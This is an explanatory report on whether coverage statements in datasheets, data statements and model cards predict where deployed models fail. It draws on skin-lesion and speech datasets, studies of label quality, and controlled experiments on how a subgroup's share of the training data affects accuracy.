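# Does training data documentation predict where deployed models fail?

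## What is a coverage statement, and what would it mean for one to predict failure?

A machine-learning model learns its task from examples, called training data. A skin cancer classifier learns from photographs of lesions labelled with diagnoses, and a speech recogniser learns from recordings with transcripts. Before release, developers measure the model's performance on a separate set of examples, called the test set. Both sets come from particular places and people, who may differ from the patients or callers the model later serves. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for any difference between the training data and the data a model receives in use.

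Since 2018, many developers have published structured documents alongside their datasets and models. A coverage statement is the part of such a document where they state which places or groups of people the data represent, and in what amounts. It might give the share of photographs from each country, or the hours of speech in each language. A subgroup is a part of the population that shares a recorded trait, such as skin type, accent, region or income. Its allocation is its share of the training data.

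A group's small share of the training data may suggest that a model will fail on that group. For example, a hospital with mostly dark-skinned patients may learn that nearly all of a classifier's training photographs show pale skin, and expect the classifier to miss cancers in its patients. This prediction can be wrong, because the model may do equally well on both groups or fail for a reason unrelated to skin. Testing it requires distinguishing what the makers documented, what someone measured on a test set, and what happened in real use. A performance gap is a difference in measured performance between two subgroups. A deployment failure is a harmful or unacceptably frequent error in real use. A performance gap on a test set may suggest that a deployment failure will occur, but it doesn't prove it.

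### Datasheets, data statements and model cards

Manufacturers of electronic components ship each part with a datasheet that lists its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the same for data. They wrote questions for dataset creators about why the dataset was made, its composition, collection, labelling, uses, distribution and upkeep. Two of the composition questions call for a coverage statement. Creators should explain whether their sample represents the larger set it comes from, including geographically, and how they checked. If the dataset identifies subpopulations, such as age groups, they should also report how the data are distributed across them. The proposal rests on the prediction that a model is "unlikely to perform well in the wild" if the setting where it is used does not match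 its data. Gebru and colleagues expected readers to use the answers to choose suitable datasets and avoid misusing them. They did not offer the datasheet as proof of what a dataset contains, and they acknowledged that creators cannot foresee every use.

*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) introduced a format for documenting collections of text and speech. The format builds on the sociolinguistic finding that pronunciation, word choice and grammar vary with the speaker. A data statement explains why the curators chose the texts and names the variety of the language (English as spoken in Palo Alto, for example, rather than just English). It also lists the age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status of both the speakers and the annotators who labelled the data, and describes the speech situation and recording quality. Bender and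 Friedman expected anyone deploying a system to compare the speakers in its data with the speakers it would serve. *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024) later extended the format to 17 elements, including a separate one for limitations.

Bender and Friedman describe an invented case in which a hospital in the American Upper Midwest builds a system that detects disease outbreaks from local tweets, and a hospital in Abuja, Nigeria, adopts it. The system performs badly in Abuja, and doctors there order unnecessary tests. After a long investigation, the developers trace the problem to a third-party component that identifies the language of each tweet. The component had been trained only on highly edited American and British English, so it labeled many Nigerian tweets "not English" and discarded them at the first step. Bender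 and Friedman argue that with a data statement for that component, the Abuja staff could have spotted the mismatch before launch. This holds only if every component is documented, because a statement about the disease model's own data would not have revealed the problem.

Model cards describe the finished model. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed a record of one to two pages with nine sections, including the model's intended use, test data and results. They wanted developers to break down the results by group, and by combinations of groups such as age and gender together. They objected that errors in commercial systems had been discovered only after release, when the people affected reported them. A good card would let a buyer see beforehand how a model's errors are distributed across groups. The cards cover training data in less detail. Mitchell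 and colleagues accepted that companies may treat it as proprietary, and in that case asked only for basic details of its distribution across groups. They also warned that a card's accuracy depends on its creators' honesty, and recommended outside audits as well.

Datasheets and model cards are still standard references. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) reports more than 2,000 citations for each proposal, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations require a datasheet for every training dataset they admit to a registry. Neither the citation counts nor the recommendation shows how often makers fill in the forms properly.

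### A real example

To try out their questions, Gebru and colleagues wrote a datasheet for Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of 13,233 news photographs of 5,749 people that computer scientists released in 2007 for research on face recognition. The datasheet's coverage statement lists the subjects as 77.5% male and 22.5% female; 83.5% White, 8.47% Black and 8.03% Asian; and 1.57% aged 20 or younger.

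Hu Han and Anil Jain of Michigan State University, not the dataset's creators, published those figures in 2014, after having three crowd workers label each image for age, gender and race. Anyone who trained a model on the dataset in its first seven years had no such figures to forecast from. The figures also record how strangers perceived the people pictured rather than how those people would describe themselves. Gebru and colleagues wrote in the datasheet's section on future uses, where a forecast would belong, that the risk of harm was minimal because the photographs were already public, though they listed further sources of bias at the end.

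The numbers could be read as a warning about dark-skinned women, and they are consistent with a well-known result, but that is much weaker than having predicted it. Gebru and colleagues cite a 2018 study in which three commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men and wrong on up to 33% of darker-skinned women. Nothing in the datasheet connects those classifiers to this dataset, and they may have been trained on other data.

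Coverage statements may describe training data or test data. According to Bender and Friedman, the make-up of the training data affects how a system will work once deployed, while the make-up of the test data limits what anyone can measure about it. If a group is missing from the test set, the developers have no result for it. A test set drawn from the same source as the training data also has that source's gaps. If the 1.57% figure for young people in Labeled Faces in the Wild refers to individuals, it comes to about 90. The standard protocol divides the collection into ten test subsets, which leaves about nine young people in each, too few for a useful error rate.

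Google's *MedGemma 1 model card*, which covers a family of medical models, describes training data and test results in separate passages. The listed training sources include PAD-UFES-20, a set of skin lesion images from a university programme in Brazil, and SCIN, a dermatology collection made with Stanford Medicine. Google tested skin condition classification on an internal dataset called US-DermMCQA, where the smaller model chose the correct answer from four options 71.8% of the time. A clinic in Brazil can learn from the card that the training data included Brazilian images, but it can't take 71.8% as the accuracy to expect for its own patients, because that score comes from a different dataset.

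### The measures, and a scale for skin

Four measures recur in the studies of dermatology and speech:

- Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test catches. If 100 patients have melanoma and the classifier flags 80 of them, its sensitivity is 80%.
- Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly clears. If 900 patients have harmless moles and it clears 810, its specificity is 90%.
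- AUROC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. At 0.9, a melanoma outscores a harmless mole in nine pairs out of ten; 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect.
- Word error rate (WER) is the number of wrongly substituted, dropped and inserted words, divided by the number of words actually spoken. If someone says "turn the lamp off now" and the transcript reads "turn the lamb off", there is one substitution and one dropped word in five, a WER of 40%.

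AUROC summarizes performance across every cut-off score, whereas sensitivity and specificity depend on the cut-off in use. A model can therefore rank cases well and still miss too many in one group. *DermFM*, an evaluation of Google's Derm Foundation model for skin images, reports high AUROC but noticeably lower sensitivity on darker skin.

That comparison relies on the Fitzpatrick skin type (FST), a six-step scale from I, the palest, to VI, the darkest. The dermatologist Thomas Fitzpatrick devised it to describe how skin reacts to sunlight, and researchers now widely use it as a label for skin tone. A coverage statement by skin type is possible only if someone has labeled the data. In their example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs of celebrities, Mitchell and colleagues listed skin type among the factors likely to affect performance, but they reported results only by age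 and gender because the public dataset had no skin-type labels.

### Four kinds of forecast

The easiest thing to predict is direction, meaning which of two groups the model will serve worse. A reader who sees that one group supplies 2% of the training data and another supplies 60% will predict worse performance for the first. Random guessing would be right half the time, so a few correct predictions are only weak evidence that coverage statements predict failure.

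Picking out the failures among many groups or places is harder. A company about to launch a model in 40 countries wants to know which handful it will do badly in, so that it can test there first. Coverage then has to identify those countries better than chance, and preferably better than other simple guesses, such as that the model will do worst in the poorest countries.

The size of a performance gap is even harder to predict. Makers state coverage in percentages or hours of data, while performance gaps are measured in points of sensitivity or word error rate. To convert one into the other, a reader needs to know how error changes with the allocation of data across groups for that kind of model and task. Halving a group's share might add one point of error or ten, and a reader can't tell which from the coverage statement alone.

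The hardest thing to predict is whether a given deployment will be acceptable, because that depends on much besides the data, including how much harm each kind of error does, whether a person checks the output, and what people would do without the model. Mitchell and colleagues give the example of a surveillance system, whose operators may care most about the people it fails to detect, while those under surveillance may care most about false detections. The same error rates can therefore be acceptable to the operators but not to the people being watched. A model can also perform equally well across groups and still be unacceptable. For example, a classifier that misses 40% of cancers in every group is unfit for a clinic.

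The documentation for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, contains an explicit forecast. Hugging Face's *Whisper*, the card for the large-v3 version, reports that accuracy in a language is "directly correlated" with the amount of training data in that language. If readers had those amounts, they could forecast the direction of differences in accuracy between languages, and perhaps rank the languages. But the card lists 1 million hours of audio with loosely checked transcripts and 4 million hours transcribed by an earlier Whisper model, without breaking down either figure by language. An earlier text, preserved in Hugging Face's *Model Card*, was a little more specific. It reported that 65% of 680,000 hours were in English and that the non-English audio covered 98 languages. The large-v3 card also warns that error rates may differ across accents, but it names no accents and gives no hours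 for them. The hardest forecast is how the model will perform in a particular context, and for that the developers strongly recommend that users run their own tests before deploying it.

### Scoring the forecast like a diagnostic test

Doctors judge a diagnostic test by comparing its results with who turns out to be ill. Researchers can judge documentation the same way. Suppose a model serves 20 groups, and a reader flags 8 of them as thinly covered based on the coverage statement. After a year in use, the model has failed 6 groups, 5 of them flagged.

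| | Failed | Did not fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as thinly covered | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Not flagged | 1 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 6 | 14 | 20 |

The flag marks 5 of the 6 groups that failed, a sensitivity of 83%, and leaves 11 of the 14 groups that did well unmarked, a specificity of 79%. Of the 8 flagged groups, 5 failed (63%), compared with 6 of all 20 groups (30%), so a flagged group was about twice as likely to fail as one picked at random. Luck is an unlikely explanation, since 8 random flags would mark 5 or more of the 6 failures less than 2% of the time. An unflagged group can still fail, as 1 of the 12 did.

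A flag is less informative when failure is rare. If only 5% of groups fail, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about one flag in six is right. A reader can also catch every failure by flagging every group, but then the flags are right no more often than the base rate. A general caution that performance may vary across accents has the same problem, since it covers every failure but doesn't help anyone choose which accents to check.

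Some groups will have no result because the makers gave no figures for them. It would be a mistake to count these groups as unflagged. *Data Cards* (Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson, 2022), which describes a later documentation format developed at Google, reports that people who work with datasets considered "known unknowns" as important to their decisions as known facts. They wanted to know, for example, whether a maker was withholding a figure as proprietary or did not have it.

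The score is meaningful only if researchers decide, before looking at the outcomes, how small a share of the training data counts as thin coverage, how many errors count as failure, and which groups to compare. Otherwise, they can easily find afterwards some respect in which the group the model failed on had too little data.

### What would count as evidence

Records from real use are the best evidence on this question, because that is where deployment failures happen. They are also the most haphazard, because they include only the errors that someone notices and reports. Mitchell and colleagues recount how Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at MIT, discovered that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. Even a well-recorded failure may have little to do with training coverage, because a new site usually brings new cameras, new staff and a different mix of cases as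 well as a different population.

Second, in external validation, researchers run a model on data from a place or source not used to build it and score the output against known answers. This catches gaps that a developer's own test set would miss, but it doesn't test how people use the model or isolate the cause of a gap. The evaluation of Derm Foundation is only a partial example, because its researchers trained small classifiers on the model's internal representations of images from two outside collections. Sensitivity was lower for Fitzpatrick types IV to VI, which the researchers attribute to bias in Google's original model. A shortage of dark skin in the data used to train the small classifiers could also have contributed.

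Controlled training experiments rank third as evidence about real use, though they are the best evidence about causes. Researchers train the same model several times, changing only one subgroup's allocation of training data, and compare the results on a fixed test set. If performance on the subgroup rises and falls with its allocation, the allocation is responsible. This effect has been shown only for that model, task and range of allocations, and may not hold in a clinic or a call centre.

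A direct test would need coverage statements published before release, a fixed rule for turning them into flags, and failures recorded afterwards. None of the works named so far is such a study. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (Winecoff and Bogen, 2024) reviews 37 proposed formats and 22 studies with empirical findings on documentation. The difficulties it reports are organisational: weak incentives, poor communication between teams, limits on what staff can do about ethical concerns, and forms that do not fit into daily work. *Reusable Templates and Guides For Documenting Datasets and Models* (McMillan-Major, Osei and colleagues, 2021) cites a survey of machine-learning projects in India, Africa and the United States, in which insufficient documentation helped cause 20% of 53 cases of data problems. The consequences were wasted effort, stalled models and abandoned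 data. This finding supports documenting data, but it does not show whether a coverage statement identifies the right groups.

Mitchell and colleagues come closest with their second example card, for a model that scores how toxic a comment is. Version 1 did badly on test sentences containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", which matches what some users had experienced. But the card came after the complaints, and the users' experience matched a test result, not a statement about what the training data covered.

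Bender and Friedman held that nobody could demonstrate the benefits of data statements in advance, because the effects emerge through practice. That seems right for the effects on a whole profession. But the narrower claim, that thin coverage predicts which groups a model will fail, can be tested wherever dated statements and failure records both exist. Even then, the test could count a useful warning as a false alarm. If the staff in Abuja had read a data statement and replaced the language component, the system might have worked, and the predicted failure would not have appeared in the records.

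## How complete and accurate are published coverage statements?

A missing coverage statement can't be used to forecast where a model will fail, and a statement with wrong figures leads to wrong forecasts. Researchers can measure how often statements are missing by counting documents and headings. Wrong figures are harder to detect because they depend on how someone classified the skin type in a photograph or the accent in a recording.

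### Model and dataset cards on Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a website where developers publish models and datasets, offers a template for the card that should accompany each. In *What's documented in AI?*, Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined the 74,970 models on the site in October 2022 and found cards for 32,111 (43%). The models with cards received 90.5% of all downloads, so the undocumented majority had few users. Liang and colleagues then used an automated keyword search to see which standard sections developers had filled in on each card.

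| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Many Training sections list only technical settings, so a Training section isn't necessarily a coverage statement. Developers discussed the training data in 32.7% of filled-out Training sections, or about a quarter of all cards, and some of those passages were about steps such as converting text to lower case. Developers mentioned limits of their data, including bias and thin coverage, in 30.1% of filled-out Limitations sections, or about 5% of all cards. In Evaluation sections, they tended to give one score for the whole test set, so a reader who found how much of the training data came from a particular group would seldom find a result for that group.

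A keyword search can also count a heading with nothing under it. Lang Oreamuno, Khan and colleagues read random samples of 378 model cards and 321 dataset cards by hand for *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023). Of the model cards, 57.7% had a heading for training data, but about half of those headings (30.2% of all the model cards) were empty. Of the dataset cards, 18% documented the source of the data and only 12% described the annotators.

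Datasets had cards even less often than models did. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, counted 24,065 datasets on Hugging Face in March 2023. Of these, 58% had a card file, but almost half of the files were empty, so only 7,433 datasets (30.9%) had usable cards. Those datasets accounted for 95% of downloads, which shows that popular datasets were more likely to be documented, as popular models were. Makers had filled in all five recommended sections for 86.0% of the 100 most downloaded datasets, compared with 7.9% of the datasets that had cards but no downloads.

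A maker can complete every section of the template without writing a coverage statement, so the 86% figure is weak evidence that the cards describe coverage. The template asks for the languages in the data but has no entry for the data's make-up by country, age or any other group of people. In the same 100 cards, the section on social impact, bias and limitations took up 2.1% of the text.

More recent surveys are smaller or measure something slightly different. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) scored 100 Hugging Face model cards and found model architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements in over 90% of them, while several categories important for transparency fell below half. Liang and colleagues found only 15.4% for evaluation, but the samples and scoring differ too much to show that practice has improved. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026)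 assessed machine-readable inventories, generated from Hugging Face, of what went into each model. The largest gaps were in the fields that draw on model cards. Description fields often contained some text but rarely a meaningful description, so counting filled fields overstates the quality of the documentation.

A complete model card is weak evidence that the model performs well. *Model Hubs and Beyond* (2025) inspected 500 model cards by hand, tested the models, and found only a weak positive correlation between a card's completeness and the model's performance.

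Lack of time doesn't fully explain the gaps, since Liang and colleagues took only about 40 minutes per card when they wrote cards for 42 models as an experiment. But nobody can report the skin types or accents in a dataset if the people who collected the data never recorded them.

### Missing labels for skin and speech

Images in public skin cancer datasets rarely come with the patient's skin type or ethnicity. In *Characteristics of publicly available skin cancer image datasets*, Wen, Khan and colleagues (2021) searched for every public dataset that developers could use to train a skin cancer classifier. They found 21 that anyone could download freely, containing 106,950 images. More than three quarters of the images came with the patient's age and sex, but only 2,236 (2.1%) came with skin type and 1,415 (1.3%) with ethnicity. Seven of the 21 datasets did not name a country of origin. The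 Hospitalist, a medical news outlet, reported that ten of the images with a recorded skin type showed type V and one showed type VI.

Little had changed three years later. Alipour, Burke and Courtney (2024), in *Skin Type Diversity in Skin Lesion Datasets*, identified 54 datasets in published research and found skin type labels in three. One was PAD-UFES-20, a Brazilian collection that Google lists among MedGemma's training sources. Of its 1,494 images with a skin type label, one was type VI, though a reader who sees "Brazil" on a model card might reasonably expect many dark-skinned patients, given the country's population. In SCIN, another of MedGemma's listed sources, type VI makes up 0.57% of the images and type V 5.27%, according to İsmail Mendi, Kose and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Non-Invasive Detection of Melanoma*.

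Country is therefore a weak substitute for skin type. So is ethnicity, because people of one ethnicity can have very different skin types. In the review by Wen and colleagues, roughly 98% of images had no recorded skin type, so the accurate entry for their coverage of dark skin is "unknown". Of the 14 datasets that named a country, 11 came only from Europe, North America or Oceania. A reader may suspect from this that coverage of dark skin is thin, but the datasets' makers did not document it.

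Even when the coverage of the training data is known, studies often don't report performance by skin type. *How is Artificial Intelligence Transforming the Skin Cancer Screening Pathway?* (Sollis, Bunnell and colleagues, 2026) is an umbrella review of 37 other reviews, 19 of which did not address skin tone or ethnicity. One review, by Liu and colleagues, found 22 studies in which people of colour made up at least 10% of the training data, but none of these studies reported performance by Fitzpatrick type. Another, by Steele and colleagues, found that 1 study in 114 reported performance across all skin types.

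Researchers could have used the 22 studies to test the forecast by checking whether better coverage went with better results on dark skin, but the studies don't report those results. Only a small minority of dermatology studies report both coverage and results, and those studies may be unusual.

Speech datasets have similar gaps. *Sound Check* (Agnew, Barnett and colleagues, 2025) collected 175 audio datasets from a year of research papers and audited nine of the largest and most widely used. It listed two of the nine as recording accent, four as recording a country or locale, and none as recording race, ethnicity or disability. (Some of the nine contain mainly music, for which accent matters less.) The papers also used 77 proprietary datasets, 61 of which the owners never released, so outsiders can't check what is in them. *Ethical and Technical Limits of Deepfake Speech Datasets* (Staněk,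 Trnovská and colleagues, 2026) audited 39 datasets for detecting faked voices and found too little demographic information to assess fairness.

The *Sound Check* audit by Agnew and colleagues wrongly lists Common Voice, a huge collection of sentences read aloud by volunteers, as having no accent data. Reid and Williams (2023), in *Common Voice and Accent Choice*, had already analysed accent entries from 14,822 of the collection's English-speaking contributors. They also compared 12 open speech datasets and found no accent information in five, including LibriSpeech, the most cited dataset in *Sound Check*. None of the 12 used a standard code for varieties of a language, which makes it hard to combine accent counts across datasets.

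### How well do skin type labels match skin colour?

Skin type labels in a dataset may be wrong. Fitzpatrick's original 1975 scale had four types, all for white skin, and types V and VI were added in 1988. Doctors assign a type after asking how a person's skin burns and tans, or people choose their own type from descriptions. Many computing researchers instead have someone judge the type from a photograph.

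In *Reliability and Validity of Image-Based and Self-Reported Skin Phenotype Metrics*, Howard, Sirotin and colleagues (2021) checked both kinds of evidence against a physical measurement. They recruited 345 volunteers in Maryland, 181 Black and 164 White, and measured the lightness of their facial skin with a colormeter, a handheld instrument that supplies its own light. Each volunteer also picked a Fitzpatrick type from six descriptions. The researchers compared these choices with the colormeter readings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings match perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

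Tau between Fitzpatrick skin type and measured skin lightness was 0.51, so, ignoring ties, the two measures ranked about three in four pairs of people in the same order. Within each racial group, tau fell to 0.23, or roughly six in ten pairs, compared with five in ten by chance. Self-reported race tracked lightness better than skin type did, at 0.68. Most of the agreement between skin type and skin colour came from the difference between Black and White volunteers, so dividing a sample like this one by skin type largely divides it by race.

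Skin colour estimates from photographs were no more reliable unless the conditions were controlled. When cameras and dates varied, lightness estimated from a photograph had a correlation of 0.45 with the colormeter reading. Estimates for the same person ranged by almost 40 points on average across pictures, about three times the difference between the averages for the two racial groups. With one camera, fixed lighting and a correction against a grey background, the correlation rose to 0.92. Public skin image collections rarely meet those conditions because they combine pictures from different clinics, cameras and smartphones.

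Howard and colleagues photographed faces and didn't ask anyone to assign Fitzpatrick types from the pictures. Benčević, Šojo and Galić (2025) came closer to dermatology in *Skin Color Measurement from Dermatoscopic Images*. They generated 10,000 artificial close-ups of skin lesions, with a known amount of melanin in the skin and 18 kinds of lighting, and used three methods to convert pixel colour into a Fitzpatrick type. Balanced accuracy, the share of correct answers averaged over the types, was between 0.27 and 0.29, compared with 0.17 for guessing among six types.

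Most errors were off by only one skin type, though. Weighted kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and penalises large errors more than small ones, was between 0.52 and 0.59. These labels might therefore be good enough to separate very pale from very dark skin, but not to report all six types. A neural network trained on the same artificial images did much better, with an accuracy of 0.72 and a kappa of 0.95, but Benčević and colleagues did not test it on photographs of real patients.

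### Accents in the speakers' own words

Unlike skin colour, accent can't be checked with an instrument, and Common Voice relies on contributors to report their own. Until mid-2022, they chose from a menu. Mozilla, which runs the project, then let them describe their accents freely, explaining that an accent can be shaped by where a person has lived, "which other languages you speak and lots of other factors".

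Contributors described their accents in incompatible ways, and nobody checks whether the entries are accurate. After merging spelling variants and translating entries from other languages, Reid and Williams counted 164 distinct accents, of which only 16 came from the menu. About two thirds of the descriptions were geographical, ranging from a continent ("European") to a single city. Others gave the strength of an accent ("little bit"), a social register ("academic") or a quality of voice ("sassy"). One contributor wrote "Indian with a tinge of an RP accent" (RP is the traditional prestige accent of England), and Reid and Williams split this entry into three separate labels.

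Researchers who want error rates by accent have to turn these entries into groups, and each team does it differently:

- *Clustering and Mining Accented Speech for Inclusive and Fair Speech Recognition* (2024) started from about 700 hours of labelled English training data with 14 accents and merged them into 8, because some had only a few hours.
- *Your Multimodal Speech Model Says I Have a Face for Radio* (2026) searched the labels for particular words. Its "UK" group consists of recordings with "England English" in the label, so a contributor who chose only a Scottish accent would not be in it.
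- *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* (2025) notes that Common Voice has a single "African" accent.

More careful collection helps, but accent labels remain open to dispute. For *The Edinburgh International Accents of English Corpus* (2023), a trained linguist standardised the speakers' own descriptions using their linguistic backgrounds and the places they had lived. The paper still stresses that the labels are not definitive, because people disagree about where one accent ends and another begins. *LID Models are Actually Accent Classifiers* later regrouped the same speakers by hand into 35 categories of second-language accent, so two studies of one corpus can report on different sets of accents. Some datasets avoid part of the problem by recording plainer facts, such as a speaker's birthplace, native language and age when they learned English, which later researchers can group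 as they need.

Documentation often gives a country, which can mean several things. A woman who grew up in Lagos and has lived in Glasgow for 20 years might upload a recording while visiting Toronto. The country of upload would be Canada and her country of origin Nigeria, while her accent might be Nigerian, Scottish or a mixture. A coverage statement that counts her recording as Canadian would be correct about the upload but would mislead anyone who wants to know how much Canadian speech the dataset contains. Labels for language variety can also be wrong. Slator's *Google Flags Serious Data Quality Issues in Public Multilingual Speech Datasets* describes a study in which Google researchers found Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written standard, labelled as Egyptian Arabic.

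### How wrong labels shrink a performance gap

Suppose a speech recogniser has a word error rate of 10% for accent A and 30% for accent B, a gap of 20 points. The test set contains 1,900 speakers with accent A and 100 with accent B, who all read the same sentences. If one accent label in ten is wrong in each group, at random, ten B speakers are counted in group A, where they make almost no difference. But 190 A speakers are counted in group B, where they outnumber the 90 correctly labelled B speakers.

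| | Correct labels | One label in ten wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers labelled A | 1,900 | 1,720 |
| Speakers labelled B | 100 | 280 |
| Error rate for label A | 10% | 10.1% |
| Error rate for label B | 30% | 16.4% |
| Performance gap | 20 points | 6.3 points |

The recogniser is exactly as bad for B speakers as before, but the measured gap has shrunk by more than two thirds. In general, the measured gap equals the true gap multiplied by (1 − *a* − *b*), where *a* and *b* are the shares of wrongly labelled people within each labelled group. Here *a* is 0.006 and *b* is 0.679. With two groups of equal size, the measured gap would be half the true gap if a quarter of the labels in each were wrong, and zero if half were wrong. The distortion is worst for small groups, because even a modest error rate in a large group can add more wrongly labelled people to a small group than it has correctly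 labelled ones. Small groups are also the ones that readers of coverage statements worry about.

The same errors distort the coverage statement. If the makers labelled their training data the same way and it had the same mix of speakers, they would report that 14% of speakers had accent B, when the true share is 5%. A reader would then see decent coverage and a small gap, and these two wrong figures would seem to confirm each other.

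Merging groups can hide a failure even when every label is true. If a single "African" label covers equal numbers of speakers from two places, with error rates of 10% and 40%, the group's error rate is 25%, which matches neither place. Labelling errors that aren't random can also exaggerate a gap. If only the speakers with the strongest accents describe them, the labelled group will have a higher error rate than the population it is supposed to represent.

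Poor labels can also make the wrong trait appear to explain a system's scores. Howard and colleagues simulated a face recognition system whose scores depended on gender, age and skin lightness, but not on race. They then used a standard statistical procedure to select the traits that explained the scores in 1,000 resampled versions of the data. With colormeter readings, the procedure selected lightness 97.2% of the time and race 16.5%. With lightness estimated from photographs taken on varied cameras and dates, it selected lightness only 29.2% of the time and race 99.6%, and the estimated effect of lightness was 0.003 instead of the true 0.01. A developer who trusted that result might collect more faces from particular racial groups and never test whether the camera was underexposing dark skin.

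## When does a group's share of the training data decide how well a model serves it?

A group's small share of the training data is a reason to expect failure only if the model learns to serve that group mainly from the group's own examples. A speech recogniser may need recordings of a particular accent, for instance, because other speakers pronounce the vowels differently. But if the model can learn what it needs from other groups' examples, it may do well on a group that supplied almost none. Controlled training experiments can distinguish these cases, and they have found that the effect of a group's share ranges from large to none.

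### A scaling law for one group

A model's error usually falls as its training set grows, quickly at first and then more slowly. Researchers call a formula for this curve a scaling law. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed one for a single group within a mixed training set:

error on the group ≈ σ² / m^p + τ² / n^q + δ

Here *m* is the number of training examples from the group, and *n* is the number from all groups together. The first term is the part of the error that only the group's own examples can reduce, and the second is the part that examples from any group can reduce. The coefficients σ² and τ² set the sizes of these two parts, and the exponents *p* and *q* determine how fast each shrinks as examples accumulate. The last term, δ, is the error that remains however much data the developers add, which blurred images or wrong diagnoses could cause.

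If developers train a separate model for each group, examples from other groups don't help and τ is zero. If group membership is irrelevant to the task, only the total number of examples matters and σ is zero. Most cases lie in between. Rolf and colleagues give a simple example in which two groups follow the same pattern, except that one group's values are all higher by a fixed amount. The model can learn the pattern from both groups, but it can learn each group's level only from that group's examples.

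An invented example shows how much can depend on these quantities. Groups A and B each supply 100 of 10,000 training examples, and the model is wrong about 26% of the people in each. Both exponents are 0.5, so the first two terms shrink with the square root of the number of examples. The developers then raise one group's share to 25%, keeping the total at 10,000.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
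| σ² | 2 | 0.1 |
| τ² | 1 | 1 |
| Floor (δ) | 5% | 24% |
| Error with 100 examples | 20% + 1% + 5% = 26% | 1% + 1% + 24% = 26% |
| Error with 2,500 examples | 4% + 1% + 5% = 10% | 0.2% + 1% + 24% = 25.2% |

Groups A and B have the same coverage and the same test result, but extra data removes most of the errors in group A and almost none in group B. For group B, the developers would have to find out what causes the errors that extra data doesn't remove.

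Extra examples also help less as a group's count grows. The first 300 would cut group A's error from 26% to 16%, and the next 2,100 would cut it only to 10%. A very low count is therefore a stronger warning than a moderately low one.

The formula depends on the number of examples from a group, not their percentage of the dataset. In a training set of a million examples, a 1% share is 10,000 examples, and group A's error would be about 7%, lower than the 10% it gets from a 25% share of the smaller set. A reader who compares two datasets by percentages could easily pick the one that gives the group a higher error.

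Rolf and colleagues show that if groups differ only in how common they are, the training mix that minimizes error across the whole population contains more data from small groups than their population share. When *p* is 0.5, a group that makes up 10% of users should supply about 19% of the data.

### How well the law fits

Rolf and colleagues tested the law on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, skin lesions, book reviews, online-course records and census data. The model's error on animals depended almost entirely on the animal examples, and the same was true of vehicles. Skin-lesion images from patients aged 55 or over helped the model with younger patients, but images from younger patients helped little with the older group. Over the middle range of allocations, overall error barely changed, while the error for each group could change considerably. Model cards usually give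 one score for the whole test set, which would hide those changes.

The law is better at describing results than at predicting them. Rolf and colleagues simulated a developer who fits it to a pilot sample of 5,000 book reviews, half from each of two genres, and then uses it to choose the mix for a new dataset. On average, the chosen mixes gave a lower error for the worse-served genre than an equal split or the natural proportions did. But across ten random pilot samples, the recommended share of one genre in a dataset of 40,000 ranged from 0.002% to 82%. If developers with thousands of labelled examples can't fit the law reliably, a reader with only a coverage statement can't use it to forecast the size of a performance gap.

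The law also assumes that adding data never hurts, but Rolf and colleagues found an exception. Their skin lesion dataset combined images from several studies. The largest study, SONIC, supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of SONIC's images were benign. Leaving SONIC out of training raised AUROC from 0.890 to 0.905 on images from the other studies.

### Eleven versions of the same training set

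Developers often train a model on a large, fairly general dataset (pre-training), then continue training it on a smaller set chosen for the task (fine-tuning). Alloula, Jones and colleagues studied how a group's share of the fine-tuning data affects the resulting model in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025).

They used four yes-or-no tasks: detecting fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones, spotting toxic online comments, and sorting red and green handwritten digits into odd and even. For each task they pre-trained a model on a random sample of the dataset. They then divided the remaining data into two groups by a recorded trait, such as the patient's sex, and built 11 fine-tuning sets of equal size in which one group's share was 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100%. They ran each version nine times and measured balanced accuracy, the average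 of the accuracy on positive and negative cases, separately for each group. Finally, they fitted a straight line to accuracy against share. (They had tried the scaling law of Rolf and colleagues, but the fits were unstable, probably because some groups did not improve at all with more data.)

A slope of 0.10 means accuracy on a group rises by 10 percentage points as its share goes from 0% to 100%. The slopes in the three real-world datasets ranged from 0 to 0.14. The table shows some of the slopes from the runs in which Alloula and colleagues retrained the whole model, averaged over the two groups in each pair.

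| Task | Trait that divides the groups | Rise in accuracy from 0% to 100% share |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Frontal or side view | 3.4 points |
| | Portable or fixed scanner | 2.6 |
| | Age | 0.9 |
| | Sex | 0.4 |
| | White or non-white | −0.3 |
| Skin lesions | Source of the images | 12.9 |
| | Location on the body | 8.2 |
| | Sex | 5.8 |
| | Age | 4.9 |
| | Random split | −1.0 |
| Comments | Mention of sexual orientation | 9.4 |
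| | Mention of race | 3.7 |
| | Before or after 2017 | 1.3 |

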